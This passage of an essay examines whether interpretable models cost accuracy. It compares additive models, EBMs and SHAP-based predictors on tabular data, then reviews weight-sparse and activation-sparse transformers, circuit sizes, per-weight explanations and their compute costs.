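Two examples chosen by an advocate can't show how common this is. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) provides a broader comparison of models' AUC on 13 real datasets.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of four kinds of black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model with one curve per feature | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from explanations of the black boxes | 0.895 |
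| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

Out of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case, the additive model ranks about 17 fewer correctly than the black boxes do. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their evidence weighs against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. They suggest that a developer could keep the black box, explain it afterwards, and lose little accuracy or understanding. The third row comes from SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to each prediction. Selbæk and Hammer turned those contributions into one curve per feature and added up the curves.

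One weakness of this alternative is that the SHAP curves reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' predictions. Much of what they missed is interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The researchers attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to these same interactions, so this kind of explanation leaves out the part of the model that justified using a black box.

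A readable model can also include some interactions. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds terms for selected pairs of features to the usual curves. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared EBMs and a new, more compact readable method with tuned black boxes on 24 real and 16 synthetic datasets. The compact method's average AUC was within 1.4 points of the black boxes', and the EBMs slightly but significantly outperformed the compact method. The synthetic datasets were stress tests for interactions, so these averages may not reflect ordinary use.

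An EBM may need very large lookup tables, however, so someone who can read any single entry may still struggle to understand the whole model. The compact method limits the number of parts a person has to read, and used roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts than the black boxes. It did worse when the outcome depended on three or more features at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes the same limit for additive models in general. They lose accuracy where complex interactions dominate, but stay competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

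### Is the real price specialist labour?

If readable and opaque models are nearly equally accurate, the main drawback of a readable model may be the extra work of building it. A developer can often get a good opaque model from a standard library with little knowledge of the subject. A readable model may need someone to choose meaningful features, check the shape of each curve with experts and decide which interactions are worth the extra complexity, and to repeat this work for each new dataset.

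Hoadley's repeated attempts to improve his scorecard and the engineers' contributions in New York both fit this argument. So do the results of *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. For classification, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a dataset gave no useful guidance on which to choose, so a developer may have to try several. Methods that explicitly searched for small models also took significantly longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax".

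This evidence supports the argument but does not show how much extra work readable models take, because none of these sources compares the hours people spent on them with the hours spent on opaque models. A fair comparison would also count the time needed to audit an opaque model and the faults that a readable model helps people find.

Developers can sometimes avoid the work of making a model interpretable. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can rely on opaque methods, with little need to make them interpretable, where other methods independently check the results. They consider opaque methods because astronomers are also short of labour and time, since telescopes already collect data faster than astronomers can analyse them. By the same reasoning, a language model needs less inspection when it writes code that reliable tests can check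 than when it gives advice nobody can check.

### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she classes as non-noisy problems because a picture of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. That classification is debatable for predicting the next word, since most sentences could continue in several ways. But the other condition, that a simple model can come close to a complex one, is much harder to meet for language. A sum of curves over the named columns of a loan table is readable, but a language model gets a sequence of tokens whose meaning depends on the rest of the text, and no short sum of curves over individual words would produce a good answer.

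Reward models fall in between, because their inputs are text but their labels are noisy, as annotators often disagree. Rudin's argument therefore gives some reason to expect readable reward models to do well, which fits the small losses of the sparse mixture-of-experts reward model. Noisy labels don't ensure this, though, since WIMHF's features missed most of what an ordinary reward model learned from HH-RLHF.

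### Training a language model with mostly zero weights

The most direct test of the trade-off in language models is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). A transformer, the standard design for language models, normally connects each neuron to thousands of others, and each connection has a weight. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all of these weights are zero.

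They trained the models on Python code in the usual way, except that after every update they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if the target is to keep half the weights and an update produces 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and −0.05, the last two become zero. They kept all the weights at the start and gradually reduced the fraction kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

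The researchers measured interpretability by the size of the circuit, the part of the network needed for a task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a set target, then counted the remaining connections. They removed parts by fixing their activations at their average values. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

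The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this explanation is correct, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close too few brackets. This happened in the circuit, the complete sparse model, and dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new mistake is stronger evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, because a small circuit can still be misleading.

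The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Interpretation therefore requires specialist labour here too, even for tasks as small as closing a bracket.

It is also uncertain how well the circuits reflect what the models do. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't match the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing activations at their averages is an imperfect test, and that their circuits would fail a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs.

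### What the sparse models cost

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size. Two ways of changing the models had different effects.

| Change | Capability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total number of weights | Worse | Better |
| More weights in total, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Better |

The second change helps because a larger network has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer connections. Both properties can therefore improve at once, but sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much training and inference compute as dense models of comparable ability.

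Much of this comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the units built for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip manages about 60 trillion. Better software could recover part of the loss, but Gao and colleagues think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or the abilities of leading models. They also had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

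Gao does not recommend the method as a way to build products. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he describes having to pretrain a special model as a downside, which the team accepts because pretraining this way makes the circuits clean. The team's preliminary alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When the team changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark.

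### Can people understand a single weight?

Small circuits for chosen tasks don't show that the rest of a sparse model is readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore sampled individual nonzero weights and tried to explain when each one matters across ordinary text. They set each weight to zero separately, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered around words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

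To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss / increase in loss without the weight)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002. The recovery is then 0.8. They also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should hardly help. If that leaves an increase of 0.009, the recovery is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8 and above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule could apply to at most half of the text, which excludes descriptions such as "always".

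The table gives the share of weights with a rule that passed on the text used to write the rules, and the share with a rule that passed reliably across ten other text samples.

| Model | Original text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
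| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable explanation. Nearly nine in ten of the apparent successes in the dense story model disappeared on new text. Roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had reliable explanations.

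Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no rule. The test also covers only weights in the MLP layers, and a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. But the method doesn't require a person to inspect each weight, so it reduces the labour that limited Gao and colleagues to three circuits.

### What a frontier shows

A frontier consists of the methods that no known alternative beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Suppose reward model A is 84% accurate and has 500 parts to read, B is 82% accurate with 20 parts, and C is 81% accurate with 200 parts. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B is more accurate and easier to read. A developer can improve on both measures by switching from C to B, but switching from B to A for more accuracy means accepting more parts to read.

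The trade-off therefore applies only to methods that are already on the frontier. Even if the best readable model is less accurate than the best opaque one, a particular pipeline may be able to become more readable without losing accuracy. Many pipelines may resemble C, since their developers never tried to make them readable. The frontier also depends on what people measure. Larger sparse models improve the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but they need more compute. The monitorability tax similarly involves using more compute to get readable reasoning at the same accuracy.

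New methods can also move the frontier. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 small models on children's stories and found that the loss approximately follows

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the MLP layers in units of 256 neurons and K is the number of neurons that can be active at once in each layer. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels this out.

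They then tested whether a language model could use a short description of a neuron to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions were 86.6% accurate for a model with eight active neurons per layer and 60.5% accurate for a dense model with the same loss (chance is 50%). However, the sparse model needed layers eight times as wide, and both models had only five layers, so the result is weak evidence of how much extra width a large model would need.

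In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a way to get sparse weights with less training. They took an ordinary trained model and replaced each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, so that each unit between the two connects to a few inputs and a few outputs. They converted all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then briefly retrained the remaining weights. The loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

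This is a saving of more than 99%, but it excludes the original training of GPT-2. That makes sense for someone studying an existing model, but not for someone deciding how to train a new one. The converted model was also only about 68% sparse, far less than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and the researchers warn that its units aren't necessarily independent or limited to one meaning. On two of four tasks, its circuits were about as compact as those of the model trained from scratch. On the other two, removing the from-scratch model's circuits had little or no effect, while the converted model's circuits still worked.

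Some improvements may need no new training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models describe their computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. If this holds widely, researchers have trained autoencoders for some tasks where the original neurons would have been enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other designs meant to be readable from the start, including sparse attention. The frontier covers only the methods that people have tried, so it can't rule out a readable language model with a smaller loss of performance or a lower cost than any known so far.
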